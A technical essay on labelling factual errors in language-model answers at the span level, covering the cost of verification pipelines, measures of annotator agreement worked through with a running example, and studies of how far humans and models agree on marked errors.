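VeriFastScore cuts the number of calls instead. It uses each sentence as a search query and joins the results into about 4,000 tokens of evidence. One small model then lists and judges all the claims in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues report that this is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall, or 9.9 times faster excluding search time. Prompting GPT-4o for the same job worked poorly, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on VeriScore's labels for about 9,000 responses. At 100 seconds per response, producing those labels one response at a time would take about 250 hours.

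VeriFastScore's speed reduces the precision of claim labels more than that of whole-response scores. Its whole-response scores correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's, but it reproduced only 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict. It gave another 18% a different verdict and missed 15%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their single verdict per response gives two to four times the throughput of claim-level VeriScore. That gain is modest for replacing 21 calls with one, but the amount of evidence to process falls by less than the number of calls. Their version of VeriScore retrieves four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, or 15,360 tokens for answer A. The single call uses eight passages of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens. VeriScore therefore processes 3.75 times as much evidence, a ratio within the range of the reported speedup.

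#### Moving the searches before training

KLCF does no searching during training. Before training, the base model writes eight answers to each question. A verifier checks their claims against a local copy of Wikipedia, and the supported claims that pass a filter become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. A second model learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up. It was right on 83% of a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. During training, small models split each response into claims, compare them with the checklist and estimate whether they are true.

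Scoring then takes 127 seconds per step instead of 1,056, which is 8.3 times faster. The paper describes the scoring speedup as 5.4-fold, but that figure is for the whole step, which falls from 1,141 seconds to 212.

The preparation takes about 20 hours on four H100 GPUs. Each step then saves 929 seconds, so the elapsed time saved exceeds the preparation time after 78 steps. With the published settings for the 14-billion-parameter model (13,230 questions, 64 per step, two passes), a run has about 413 steps and would save about 107 hours before subtracting the preparation time.

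Li, Wang and colleagues call the checklists and scoring models permanently reusable, even for models of other sizes. But they built separate ones for each of their three model sizes, because the material comes from a particular base model's output. If the base model always wrongly gave Renn's year of birth as 1874, the checklist would have no entry for his year of birth, and only the estimate from memory could catch the error.

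Checking claims in advance still costs money. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the verifier judged about 693,000 claims, which would take people almost 35,000 hours at three minutes each. Model labels have their clearest advantage here, since no realistic annotation budget would cover that many claims.

### What a span adds

These pipelines are of little use for estimating the extra cost of marking a span, because most of their work is splitting, searching and reading. Text2Grad isolates that cost better. In its pipeline, GPT-4o reads a prompt and a response, writes a short critique, and quotes the phrases that are good or bad. GPT-4o judges general quality and does not search for evidence.

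On UltraFeedback, a collection of general questions and answers, marking phrases took 40.1 tokens per sample, compared with 273.3 for labelling every token in the response. For programming problems, the figures were 50.1 and 170.4. Most tokens are neutral, and span annotation leaves them out. Wang and colleagues put the total cost of span annotation in 2025 at $0.0036 per UltraFeedback sample, $0.0025 per programming problem and $0.0016 per summary.

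They also say that spans reduce annotation costs by 85 to 90%. The token counts for UltraFeedback fall by 85%, but those counts leave out the cost of reading the response and writing the critique. GPT-4o read about 420 tokens per sample and wrote about 100, judging by the totals behind the $0.0036 price. Replacing the 40 tokens of span marks with 273 tokens of token labels would raise the price to about $0.0071, so spans would cut the price by about half rather than by 85%. This estimate is rough because the token counts cover about 60,000 samples and the prices about 12,000.

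Comparing span marking with no marking is more useful for a developer. The forty tokens that mark the spans cost 0.06 cents, a sixth of the price per sample. That share would be smaller if the model checked facts, because it would also need evidence. If it read 4,096 tokens of documents, as Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier does, the reading would cost about 2.3 cents per response at the same rates, while the span marks would still cost 0.06 cents.

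## How to measure agreement on spans

A label is of little use for training if a second annotator would have given a different one. Agreement is easy to measure for verdicts on whole responses or sentences, but with spans, the same two sets of marks can get an agreement score anywhere from 0 to 0.67, depending on the measure.

Suppose two annotators, Mara and Joel, mark the factual errors in answer A. Mara marks "born in 1874" and "won the Copley Medal". Joel marks only "1874". Joel has missed the false claim about the medal. He has also marked one word where Mara marked three, but this difference is harmless because both found the wrong year. Ideally, a measure would separate the missed error from the shorter mark, but most measures combine them in one number.

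### Why kappa needs fixed units

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both annotators. Kappa corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator labelled at random at their own usual rate. When we convert the marks to sentence labels, Mara labels two of the six sentences wrong and Joel labels one wrong. They agree on five, so $p_o$ is 0.83. By chance, both would label a sentence wrong with probability 2/6 × 1/6 and right with probability 4/6 × 5/6, so $p_e$ is 0.61 and kappa is 0.57.

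This calculation needs a list of items that both annotators labelled. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that free spans don't provide one, because each annotator decides how many spans to mark and where. Treating every possible stretch of text as an item doesn't help. Answer A has 2,346 stretches of one or more whole words, and Mara and Joel treat all but three of them alike, so they would have 99.9% agreement but a kappa of about zero.

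The usual solution is to divide the text into fixed units after the annotators have finished. The result then depends on the unit:

| Unit | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1 of 1 | undefined |
| Sentence | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0.57 |
| Claim | 14 of 15 (93%) | 0.63 |
| Word | 62 of 68 (91%) | 0.23 |

Kappa is undefined for the whole response because both annotators found an error, so $p_e$ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. The same would happen with a thousand responses if both annotators found an error in every one. Kappa over sentences or claims does not depend on where a mark starts and ends within them, while kappa over words counts "born" and "in" as two more disagreements.

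Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For two annotators with no missing labels, alpha is close to kappa but not identical, because alpha pools both annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement and adjusts for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes the two as equivalent in this case. Mara and Joel disagree on one of six sentences, and three of their 12 labels are "wrong". Two labels drawn at random from the 12 differ with probability 2 × 3 × 9 / (12 × 11), or 0.41, so alpha is 1 − (1/6) / 0.41, or 0.59.

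Alpha also depends on how the developer groups the labels. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked spans in summaries and rated how serious each problem was, and each summary was then given its worst rating. Alpha was 0.748 for the two clear-cut ratings, 0.679 when benign additions counted as correct, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third class. Keeping only the worst rating also discards the location of the errors, so Mara and Joel would agree completely even if Joel had marked only "Leeds".

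### Rare errors

Percent agreement is not very informative when errors are rare. In the financial answers used to test BALTO, 2.77% of tokens were wrong. An annotator who marked nothing would agree with a perfect annotator on more than 97% of tokens, but their kappa would be 0.

In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that could trigger cognitive biases, two annotators checked 50 articles for the bandwagon effect. One found it in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 articles (90%), but kappa was only 0.23. These counts imply that only one article was marked by both annotators, so the low kappa fairly describes how well they found the same cases.

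Some statisticians consider such low kappas a flaw in the measure and prefer Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable when one label is rare. AC1 would be 0.89 for these 50 articles, but that mostly reflects agreement on articles without the bandwagon effect, so it is a poor guide for a developer who is paying annotators to find rare errors.

Kappa is less sensitive to this problem when annotators mark a lot of text. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) reports a character-level kappa of 0.580 with raw agreement of about 0.80. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 0.52, so the annotators marked roughly 40% of the text if they marked at similar rates.

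### Measures that compare the marks

Other measures leave out the text that neither annotator marked, so a long correct passage can't raise the score. The overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union), divides the text marked by both annotators by the text marked by either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap J|}{|M \cup J|}$$

Mara's marks cover 32 characters and Joel's cover four, all inside Mara's. The overlap score is 4/32, or 0.125. *BAIT* uses a related measure on words, which doubles the number of shared words and divides by the sum of both annotators' word counts. Mara marked seven words and Joel one, which gives 2 × 1 / (7 + 1), or 0.25. Neither measure shows how many separate errors the annotators saw. One mark on "born in 1874 in Leeds" would score almost the same as two adjoining marks on the same words.

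Precision, recall and F1 compare whole marks. Kasner and colleagues use a version with partial credit, in which each mark earns the share of its characters that the matching mark covers:

$$P = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\frac{|m \cap j|}{|m|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\frac{|m \cap j|}{|j|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In this formula, $|M|$ and $|J|$ are the numbers of marks, $|m|$ and $|j|$ are lengths in characters, and $|m \cap j|$ is the number of characters that two matching marks share. Joel's mark covers 4 of the 12 characters in "born in 1874" and none of the 20 in "won the Copley Medal", so $P$ is (0.33 + 0) / 2, or 0.17. Mara's marks cover all of Joel's, so $R$ is 1. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.29. Swapping the annotators swaps $P$ and $R$ but doesn't change F1.

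If annotators also assign categories, Kasner and colleagues count an overlap only when the categories match. If Mara had called the year "contradicted" and Joel had called it "unverifiable", their F1 would fall to 0. Kasner and colleagues also report an F1 that ignores categories, which would still be 0.29 here. The difference between the two scores shows how much disagreement comes from choosing the category.

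F1 can also count matches without partial credit, but then someone must decide how much overlap makes a match. *CuRIAM* (2023), a dataset of marked passages from US Supreme Court opinions, reports one F1 that requires identical boundaries and another that accepts any overlap. For Mara and Joel, these would be 0 and 0.67. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which contains contributions to citizen consultations, requires the shared text to make up at least a set proportion of each mark. Its annotators scored 0.72 with a 50% threshold and 0.42 when boundaries had to match exactly. At 50%, Mara and Joel would score 0, because "1874" is a third of "born in 1874".

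The next table shows what happens if Joel's marks differ from Mara's in only one of the two ways. In the second row, he uses her boundaries but misses the error about the medal. In the third, he finds both errors but marks fewer words than she does.

| Joel's marks | Sentence kappa | Word kappa | Overlap score | Partial-credit F1 | Exact F1 | Any-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1874" | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.125 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.67 |
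| "born in 1874" | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "1874" and "Copley Medal" | 1 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |

Word kappa is the same whether Joel misses an error or leaves four unimportant words unmarked. Partial-credit F1 is slightly higher when he misses the error, and exact F1 is much higher. Only sentence kappa and any-overlap F1 are perfect when he finds both errors but leaves those words unmarked, because they ignore boundaries.

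### Gamma

Gamma is a chance-corrected measure designed for free spans. A program first looks for the best way to pair one annotator's marks with the other's. It adds up the differences in position and category between paired marks, with a cost for any mark left without a partner, to get the "disorder" $\delta$. It then estimates the disorder expected by chance, $\delta_e$, by placing real annotations at random positions. *Seshat* (2020), a tool for managing the annotation of audio recordings, gives the final step:

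$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta_e}$$

A gamma of 1 means identical annotations, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and there is no lower limit. For answer A, gamma would pair "born in 1874" with "1874" and leave the medal unpaired. Estimating $\delta_e$ requires random sampling, which isn't practical by hand.

Unlike the overlap measures, gamma can count two marks as partly agreeing when they are close together but don't overlap. This makes more sense for finding where a topic begins in a conversation than for marking factual errors. If Mara marked "born in 1874" and Joel marked "in Leeds", gamma could treat these as a near match even though they dispute different facts.

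Gamma is undefined if either annotator marks nothing, so researchers usually leave those responses out. This removes disagreements over whether a response contains any error. It also removes more data as models improve, because more responses have no errors to mark.

### Three proposed repairs

Kasner and colleagues fill this gap with a separate score for responses in which at least one annotator marked nothing. If the other annotator made $n$ marks, the score is

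$$S_\emptyset = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

Two annotators who both leave a response unmarked score 1. If Joel had marked nothing in answer A, he and Mara would score 1/3. Scoring such responses is better than dropping them, but this method penalises missed errors only lightly. An annotator who misses the only error in a response still gets 0.5, however long the other annotator's mark is.

Averaging agreement scores across responses can hide missed errors. With 15 claims per response and 1% of claims false, about 86% of responses contain no error, and nearly all the others contain one. An annotator who never marked anything would still average about 0.93 against a perfect annotator. A developer should therefore report the score separately for responses that one annotator marked and the other did not, or count those responses.

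Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, propose a repair for comparisons with several annotators. Their system took part in a competition to locate hallucinations, in which the reference was the text that more than half the annotators had marked. After finding that their own marks overlapped poorly with that reference, they introduced MaxIoU:

$$\text{MaxIoU} = \max_i \frac{|A \cap B_i|}{|A \cup B_i|}$$

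Here $A$ is the set of marks under test and $B_i$ is the set from annotator $i$. The score is the overlap between $A$ and the annotator's set that matches it best, so a model isn't penalised for following one reasonable annotator's boundaries instead of a combination that no annotator chose.

Suppose a model marks "1874" and "Copley Medal" in answer A. With two annotators, a majority means both, so the combined reference is just "1874" and the model's overlap score is 0.25. MaxIoU compares the model with Mara and gives 0.5. A second model that marks only "1874" matches Joel exactly and scores 1 under either method. MaxIoU narrows the gap between the two models from 0.75 to 0.5, but the model that misses the medal still scores higher. Adding annotators also can't lower a MaxIoU score, so scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators aren't comparable.

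Rykov and colleagues observe that annotators often mark a whole phrase or sentence when only one word is wrong. In one of their examples, a summary names the navigation app Waze as the leading cause of felonious deaths of police officers, but the source names ambush attacks. The annotation covers the entire 118-character sentence. A system that marked only "Waze" would find the exact error, but its overlap score would be about 0.03.

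Their Span Coverage F1 counts a predicted mark as correct if it lies entirely inside a reference mark, and a reference mark as found if it contains at least one predicted mark. Marking only "Waze" then scores 1, but so would marking only "officers" or any other word in the sentence. If a reference mark covered "born in 1874 in Leeds", a system could get full credit for marking "Leeds" even if the town was correct.

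Span Coverage F1 also depends on whose marks are the reference. With Mara's as the reference, Joel's single mark has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. With Joel's as the reference, Mara scores 0 because her "born in 1874" doesn't fit inside his "1874". The measure is therefore unsuitable for agreement between two people when neither is the authority. It is more useful for testing a system against deliberately broad annotations, provided that someone checks a sample of the matches.

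### Which figures to report

No single figure covers both missed errors and differences in boundaries, so a developer should report them separately. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) takes a similar approach to freely marked passages in court decisions. It reports a form of alpha calculated over all characters, which includes agreement on unmarked text. It also reports an F1 for marks that an algorithm has paired one to one, which shows how well individual marks correspond.

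For factual errors, four figures are enough:

| What to measure | Figure | Mara and Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response has an error | Number of responses marked by both, by one and by neither | Both marked it |
| Which sentences or claims are wrong | Kappa, with percent agreement | 0.57 for sentences, 5 of 6 |
| Whether they found the same errors | Any-overlap F1, with marks paired one to one | 0.67 |
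| How closely the boundaries match | Average overlap score of the paired marks | 0.33 |

The last two figures are most useful together. They would be 0.67 and 1 if Joel had missed the medal but copied Mara's boundaries, and 1 and 0.47 if he had found both errors but marked fewer words. Without one-to-one pairing, an annotator who marked all of answer A as one error would overlap with every mark and get a perfect F1.

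Which agreement figure matters most depends on the planned training method. Wu and colleagues converted spans to sentence labels, so disagreements about where a span starts or ends within a sentence had no effect on their rewards. BALTO penalises individual tokens, so span boundaries determine which words the model learns to avoid.

James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every agreement score. To calculate one for spans, a developer should resample whole responses. The 68 words of answer A are not independent judgments, and treating them that way would make the interval far too narrow. The scores should also come from labels made before the annotators discussed their disagreements, as in *BAIT*. Ranges of kappa have conventional descriptions, such as "moderate" and "substantial", though researchers dispute the cut-offs. James notes that F1 and gamma have no standard scale,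 so an F1 of 0.6 means little unless it is compared with another F1 from the same task and matching rule.

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. If Mara had also overlooked the medal and marked only "1874", she and Joel would score 1 on every overlap measure above, and the false claim would go into training as correct text. To detect errors that everyone misses, a developer needs some responses with known errors, like the nonsense words that Kocmi and colleagues planted in translations.

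## How far human annotators agree

Two people who check an answer against the same short document usually agree on which sentences are wrong, but seldom agree on exactly where each error starts and ends. With longer documents or vaguer rules, they often disagree even on whether the answer contains an error. Agreement scores are hard to compare across studies because the annotators, documents and instructions differ. The best evidence on how much detail people can agree on comes from studies that measured agreement between the same people on the same text in more than one way.

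### The same text at two levels of detail

Wu and colleagues had two workers label each of 300 model outputs. For 92% of sentences, the two agreed on whether there was a factual error. Their agreement on exact boundaries was low, although they were instructed to keep each span as short as possible and limit it to one piece of information. Wu and colleagues therefore converted the spans into a verdict for each sentence before training.

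They also observed that workers agreed more on each type of error than on which of two outputs was better, which they attribute to the error types' more concrete definitions. Part of the difference may arise because workers could call a comparison a tie. With three options instead of two, fewer of their choices would match by chance.

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had professional annotators mark unsupported text in nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. Two annotators labelled each answer independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level.

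The drop to 78.8% agreement on spans suggests that spans are harder, but its size means little because Niu and colleagues do not define the span measure. If 78.8% of marks had identical boundaries, these annotators were far more consistent than Wu and colleagues' workers. If 78.8% of marks overlapped with one of the other annotator's, about a fifth of marks had no counterpart. If the figure is the share of characters with the same label, agreement was poor, because both annotators would leave most of an answer unmarked anyway, and those characters would count as agreement. The page layout may have raised agreement at both levels, because annotators saw all six answers beside the document and could use a fact they had looked up for one answer to judge the others.

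The gap between agreement on whole responses and agreement on spans is widest in CH-Wang and colleagues' dataset of liked and disliked passages. Four annotators labelled the same 100 items. They reached a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.47 on which response was better. If each response wins about half the time, two annotators would make the same choice in roughly 74% of cases. Agreement on exact spans and the reasons for them was negligible.

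CH-Wang and colleagues reply that this doesn't mean the annotators actively disagreed. Nobody had asked them to mark every good or bad passage, so one annotator might skip a passage that another had marked and still endorse the mark if asked. That is plausible for complaints about style, since someone who has already marked three paragraphs as wordy has little reason to mark a fourth. Exact matching also misses agreement when two annotators make the same complaint but mark slightly different boundaries. But the reply depends on a guess about what annotators would have said about one another's marks.

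CH-Wang and colleagues treat variation between annotators as information about the breadth of human preferences. This is less convincing for facts, since a person has only one year of birth. The harm done by an error that annotators miss depends on the training method. CH-Wang and colleagues' method rewrites only the marked passages, so a missed error appears in both versions of a pair and has little effect. Wu and colleagues' reward model learns from unmarked sentences as examples of correct ones, so a missed error is treated as correct in training.

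### What the percentages are worth

Percent agreement looks better when errors are rare, so 92% in one study may be worth less than 92% in another. If two annotators mark errors at the same rate $p$, they would disagree by chance on $2p(1-p)$ of the items. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1-p_o}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. The conversions below are estimates, because they assume equal rates and take $p$ from the published labels, not from the two annotators' own marks.

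In *RAGTruth*, 43.1% of responses contain an error, so 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. Only 406 of GPT-4's 2,965 responses (14%) contain an error. If annotators also agreed on 91.8% of GPT-4's responses, kappa would be about 0.65.

The error rate in Wu and colleagues' data is uncertain. Their training data had 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 without any error, a rate of 32%, which gives a kappa of about 0.82. But these counts leave out sentences that were only irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The 92% agreement presumably covers those too, and including them would lower the error rate. The outputs had 15,438 sub-sentences (pieces split at commas and semicolons) and can't have had more sentences than that, so the rate is at least 10%. Kappa is therefore between 0.57 and 0.82, and would be 0.69 at an error rate of 15%.

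Even that range may overstate agreement. When both workers marked a sentence as irrelevant, they skipped its facts but still counted as agreeing that it had no factual error.

Converting percentage agreement to kappa can also change which task ranks higher. Wu and colleagues' workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences about relevance and on 85% of outputs about whether information was missing. About half of the sub-sentences had a relevance error, while three quarters of the outputs were incomplete, so agreement by chance was more likely for missing information. The estimated kappas are 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for missing information.

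The same effect will make labels look worse as models improve. Suppose that each of two annotators catches 90% of wrong sentences and mistakenly marks 2% of correct ones, independently of the other. These rates are invented, but when 32% of sentences are wrong, they give about the 92% agreement that Wu and colleagues observed.

| Sentences with an error | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
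| 32% | 92% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.27 |

The annotators are equally careful in every row, but when only 1% of sentences contain errors, about 69% of the sentences they mark as false are true, and kappa falls. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because a developer who trained a model on one annotator's marks would mostly penalise true sentences.

### When whole responses are hard to judge

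Agreement on whole responses can be much lower than in *RAGTruth*. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), a Llama 2 model wrote news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions from supplied information. Three annotators marked unsupported text in every response. They had first practised on 50 responses per task, and the researchers had revised the guidelines to address the resulting errors and disagreements.

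Annotators judging whether a response contained any unsupported text reached a kappa of 0.39 for summaries, 0.50 for replies and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. Given the error rates in the final labels, this implies that two annotators agreed on roughly 75%, 79% and 78% of responses, respectively.

Another professional annotator, called the expert, then labelled the test responses. The expert could see the other annotators' labels for the training data and had received feedback on a practice round. The next table compares the expert's F1 against the majority labels of the original three annotators with that of a random guesser, which flags text at the rate that gives the best F1 on separate validation data. Span F1 is the partial-credit version.

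| Task | Kappa, three annotators | Response F1, expert | Response F1, random | Span F1, expert | Span F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Conversation replies | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

At the response level, random guessing does about as well as calling every response wrong. The expert's 0.89 for conversation replies is less impressive than it looks because 70% of the replies contained an error. On summaries, a trained professional matched the majority only moderately better than someone guessing without reading them. The expert barely beat chance at identifying which restaurant descriptions had an error, but did far better than chance at finding the unsupported words. When about half of the responses contain an error, a response-level score can hide agreement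 on where the errors are.

The amount annotators had to read explains some of these differences. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues suggest that summaries were the hardest to judge because annotators had to check each statement against a long article. To make their question-answering task easier, Niu and colleagues chose questions about daily life and supplied only three passages for each. Wu and colleagues gave their workers a human-written reference answer as well as the passages.

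Annotators checking restaurant descriptions reached a kappa of just 0.55, even though each description needs checking against only a handful of attributes. The difficulty was deciding what the attributes support. A sensible annotator could easily accept wording that the guidelines count as an error, such as "1 out of 5" for a customer rating of "low", or "high prices" for prices of "more than £30".

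Agreement can be low even among experts. Most of the 11 annotators behind *FaithBench* specialised in detecting hallucinations, and about half had published on the subject. Yet Bao and colleagues report that agreement in the first, independent round could be as low as 0. The published alphas measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences, though anyone who was confident could keep their original label.

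Even then, counting "questionable" as a separate class lowered alpha from 0.679 to 0.58, so much of the remaining disagreement was about borderline cases. *FaithBench* is also deliberately hard, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Annotators should disagree less about ordinary summaries.

### When another team repeats the labelling

Annotators who share a briefing and guidelines also share habits, so they may agree with each other more than an outsider would agree with them. Huang and colleagues tested this on Mu-SHROOM, the dataset from the competition they entered, by relabelling the English validation set themselves and comparing their marks with the official ones.

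The annotators' average overlap score was 0.43, ranging from 0.37 for the worst annotator on the team to 0.48 for the best. If two annotators mark equal amounts of text, a score of 0.43 means that about 60% of the words each one marks are also marked by the other. For comparison, Joel scored 0.5 against Mara when he found both errors but marked fewer words.

The score doesn't show whether the team found different errors or drew different boundaries around the same ones. Huang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because they lacked the exact reference texts used for the official labels and may have followed different guidelines. Either could change which claims count as errors, so boundaries may not explain the whole gap.

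### Presence, type and position

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, scored agreement separately on whether a text contains an error, what type of error it is, and which words are wrong. The texts were answers to questions about images, so annotators checked them against a picture rather than a document. Three people labelled each text. Some texts were a random sample of model outputs, some were outputs that a model selected to balance the types of error, and the rest were answers that people wrote with a deliberate mistake.

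Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on presence with a form of Krippendorff's alpha that fixes chance agreement at 50%, however rare errors are. The scores convert easily to percent agreement but aren't comparable with ordinary kappas. The last column covers only texts in which all the annotators found an error.

| Text | Alpha for presence | Implied agreement | Alpha for type |
|---|---|---|---|
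| Random model outputs | 0.41 | about 70% | 0.43 |
| Selected model outputs | 0.46 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Human-written errors | 0.57 | about 78% | 0.63 |

The same group of annotators labelled all three kinds of text, so the differences in agreement come mainly from the texts. Planted errors are easier to agree on, partly because the writers were told to include a single type of mistake that annotators could spot from the picture alone. A developer who tests annotators only on planted errors will overestimate how well they agree on real output.

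Even with planted errors, two annotators disagreed more than a fifth of the time about whether a text contained an error. Some annotators marked nothing in texts that the writer had made wrong on purpose. Mickus and colleagues take this as a sign of how subjective hallucinations can be, but it could equally be inattention.

For the selected model outputs, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.42. It fell to 0.31 when the marks also had to match in type, so about a quarter of the overlap was between marks of different types. Annotators most often confused "invention", for something absent from the picture, with "mischaracterization", for something present but wrongly described. A developer who only needs to know which words are wrong can avoid this disagreement by not asking for types.

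In one French example from the dataset, annotators objected to the same statements, but the overlap between their marked spans was low. A model had answered that a black sheep was grazing, with its head lowered towards the surrounding lawn. All three annotators marked the answer as an invention. One marked four short phrases (90 characters), another marked two longer stretches (111 characters), and the third marked all 168 characters. Presence and type agreement are perfect, but the pairwise overlap scores are 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66. Annotators had been told to mark the fewest characters that would need to change, and warned against marking full sentences.

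### Why annotators disagree

These disagreements have five main causes. Only boundary disagreements disappear when a developer converts spans to sentence or response labels.

| Cause | Example in answer A | Labels it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Mara marks "born in 1874", Joel marks "1874" | Spans |
| Omission | Joel overlooks the medal | All |
| Evidence | Mara's source gives 1878, Joel's gives 1874 | All |
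| Definition | The article doesn't mention the medal, and only Mara counts unsupported claims as errors | All |
| Severity | Mara thinks the false medal is worse than the wrong year, Joel doesn't | Preferences and severity ratings, and verdicts that ignore minor errors |

Annotators disagree about span boundaries even when told to mark as little as possible. In the 2023 study, where a sentence called a restaurant "high rated", one annotator marked both words and another marked only "high". CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found that their annotators generally agreed on what was wrong and differed mainly in where they started and stopped marking. If that holds for other datasets, much of the low agreement on exact spans is harmless unless the training method penalises individual tokens.

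Omissions are more serious, and converting to a coarser label only sometimes hides them. Joel can miss the error about the medal and still correctly say that answer A contains an error, because he found the wrong year. If the year had been right, he would have mistakenly labelled the whole response correct. As models improve and more of their flawed answers contain only one error, a missed error will more often make the response-level label wrong too.

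Annotators can rely on different evidence even when they have the same document. In one news article from the 2023 study, a weather service first forecasts 13 to 20 named storms and later lowers this to 13 to 19. The guidelines require annotators to mark a summary that gives the forecast as 13 to 20 as wrong, but an annotator who stops reading at the first forecast will accept it and disagree with one who reads on. Annotators who search for their own sources can end up with different evidence in many more ways.

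The definition of an error determines whether annotators mark claims that may be true but have no support in the source. Niu and colleagues count these as errors, such as when a model says a restaurant takes credit cards and the supplied data doesn't mention payment. They add a separate tag to such claims so that the dataset's users can apply a different rule. They do the same when a data field is blank and the model reads the blank as "no". Without a written rule, one annotator might treat a blank Wi-Fi field as evidence that there is no Wi-Fi, while another might call that an invention.

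A written rule can also be hard to apply consistently. In the conversation task of the 2023 study, annotators had to ignore the opinion "it is pretty hard" if the reply also contained supported information, but mark the whole reply as unsupported if it contained only the opinion. An annotator who forgets this exception will label the whole response differently from one who remembers it.

Annotators may agree that a sentence contains an error but disagree about its severity, which matters most when they have to weigh errors against each other. *RAGTruth* includes an answer recommending a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy "for the best pictures". The source recommends those weeks for good pictures but says the best ones come between weeks 24 and 30. The published label is "evident conflict", the more serious of the dataset's two grades of contradiction, but another annotator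 might reasonably call the difference subtle. Both would mark the sentence, so they would give it the same yes-or-no verdict.

Annotators who find the same errors can still disagree about which answer they prefer. Suppose one version of answer A contains only the wrong year and another contains only the false medal. Mara and Joel could mark identical words in each version and still disagree about which is better.

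## How far models agree with human annotators

Models and people usually agree on whether a short answer is right when both can compare it with a reference answer, but they agree much less on which words of a longer text are wrong. People also miss errors and mark correct text as wrong, so a low agreement score doesn't always mean the model is at fault.

### Six models on three marking tasks

Kasner and colleagues had six models mark texts that people had also marked, in three tasks. The data-to-text task was to find errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from structured data. The translation task was to find major and minor errors, and the propaganda task was to find 18 persuasion techniques in news articles. Only the data-to-text task tests whether a text is faithful to data, and only three of its six categories concern accuracy (contradictory,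 not checkable and misleading). The rest cover incoherence, repetition and other faults.

Crowdworkers who had passed a test marked the data-to-text outputs, professional translators marked the translations, and experts marked the propaganda. The table compares each model's marks with theirs, using gamma and the partial-credit F1 that requires categories to match.

| Annotator | Data-to-text F1 | Gamma | Translation F1 | Gamma | Propaganda F1 | Gamma |
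|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| People with one another | 0.44 | 0.40 | – | – | – | 0.31 |

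The data-to-text figures in the last row measure agreement among the researchers on 12 outputs, and the propaganda figure measures agreement among the experts before they settled their differences. Kasner and colleagues report that o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly matched the level of agreement among crowdworkers on data-to-text, so the crowdworkers presumably agreed with one another less than the researchers did. They describe the models' overall agreement with people as moderate, which is a generous description because the best gamma is 0.27 and 0 means chance. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

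Models and human annotators disagree partly over error categories. Ignoring the categories raises o3-mini's data-to-text F1 from 0.33 to 0.46 and Gemini's from 0.28 to 0.46. Agreement also depends on the instructions, as removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt cut Llama's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 in a preliminary test.

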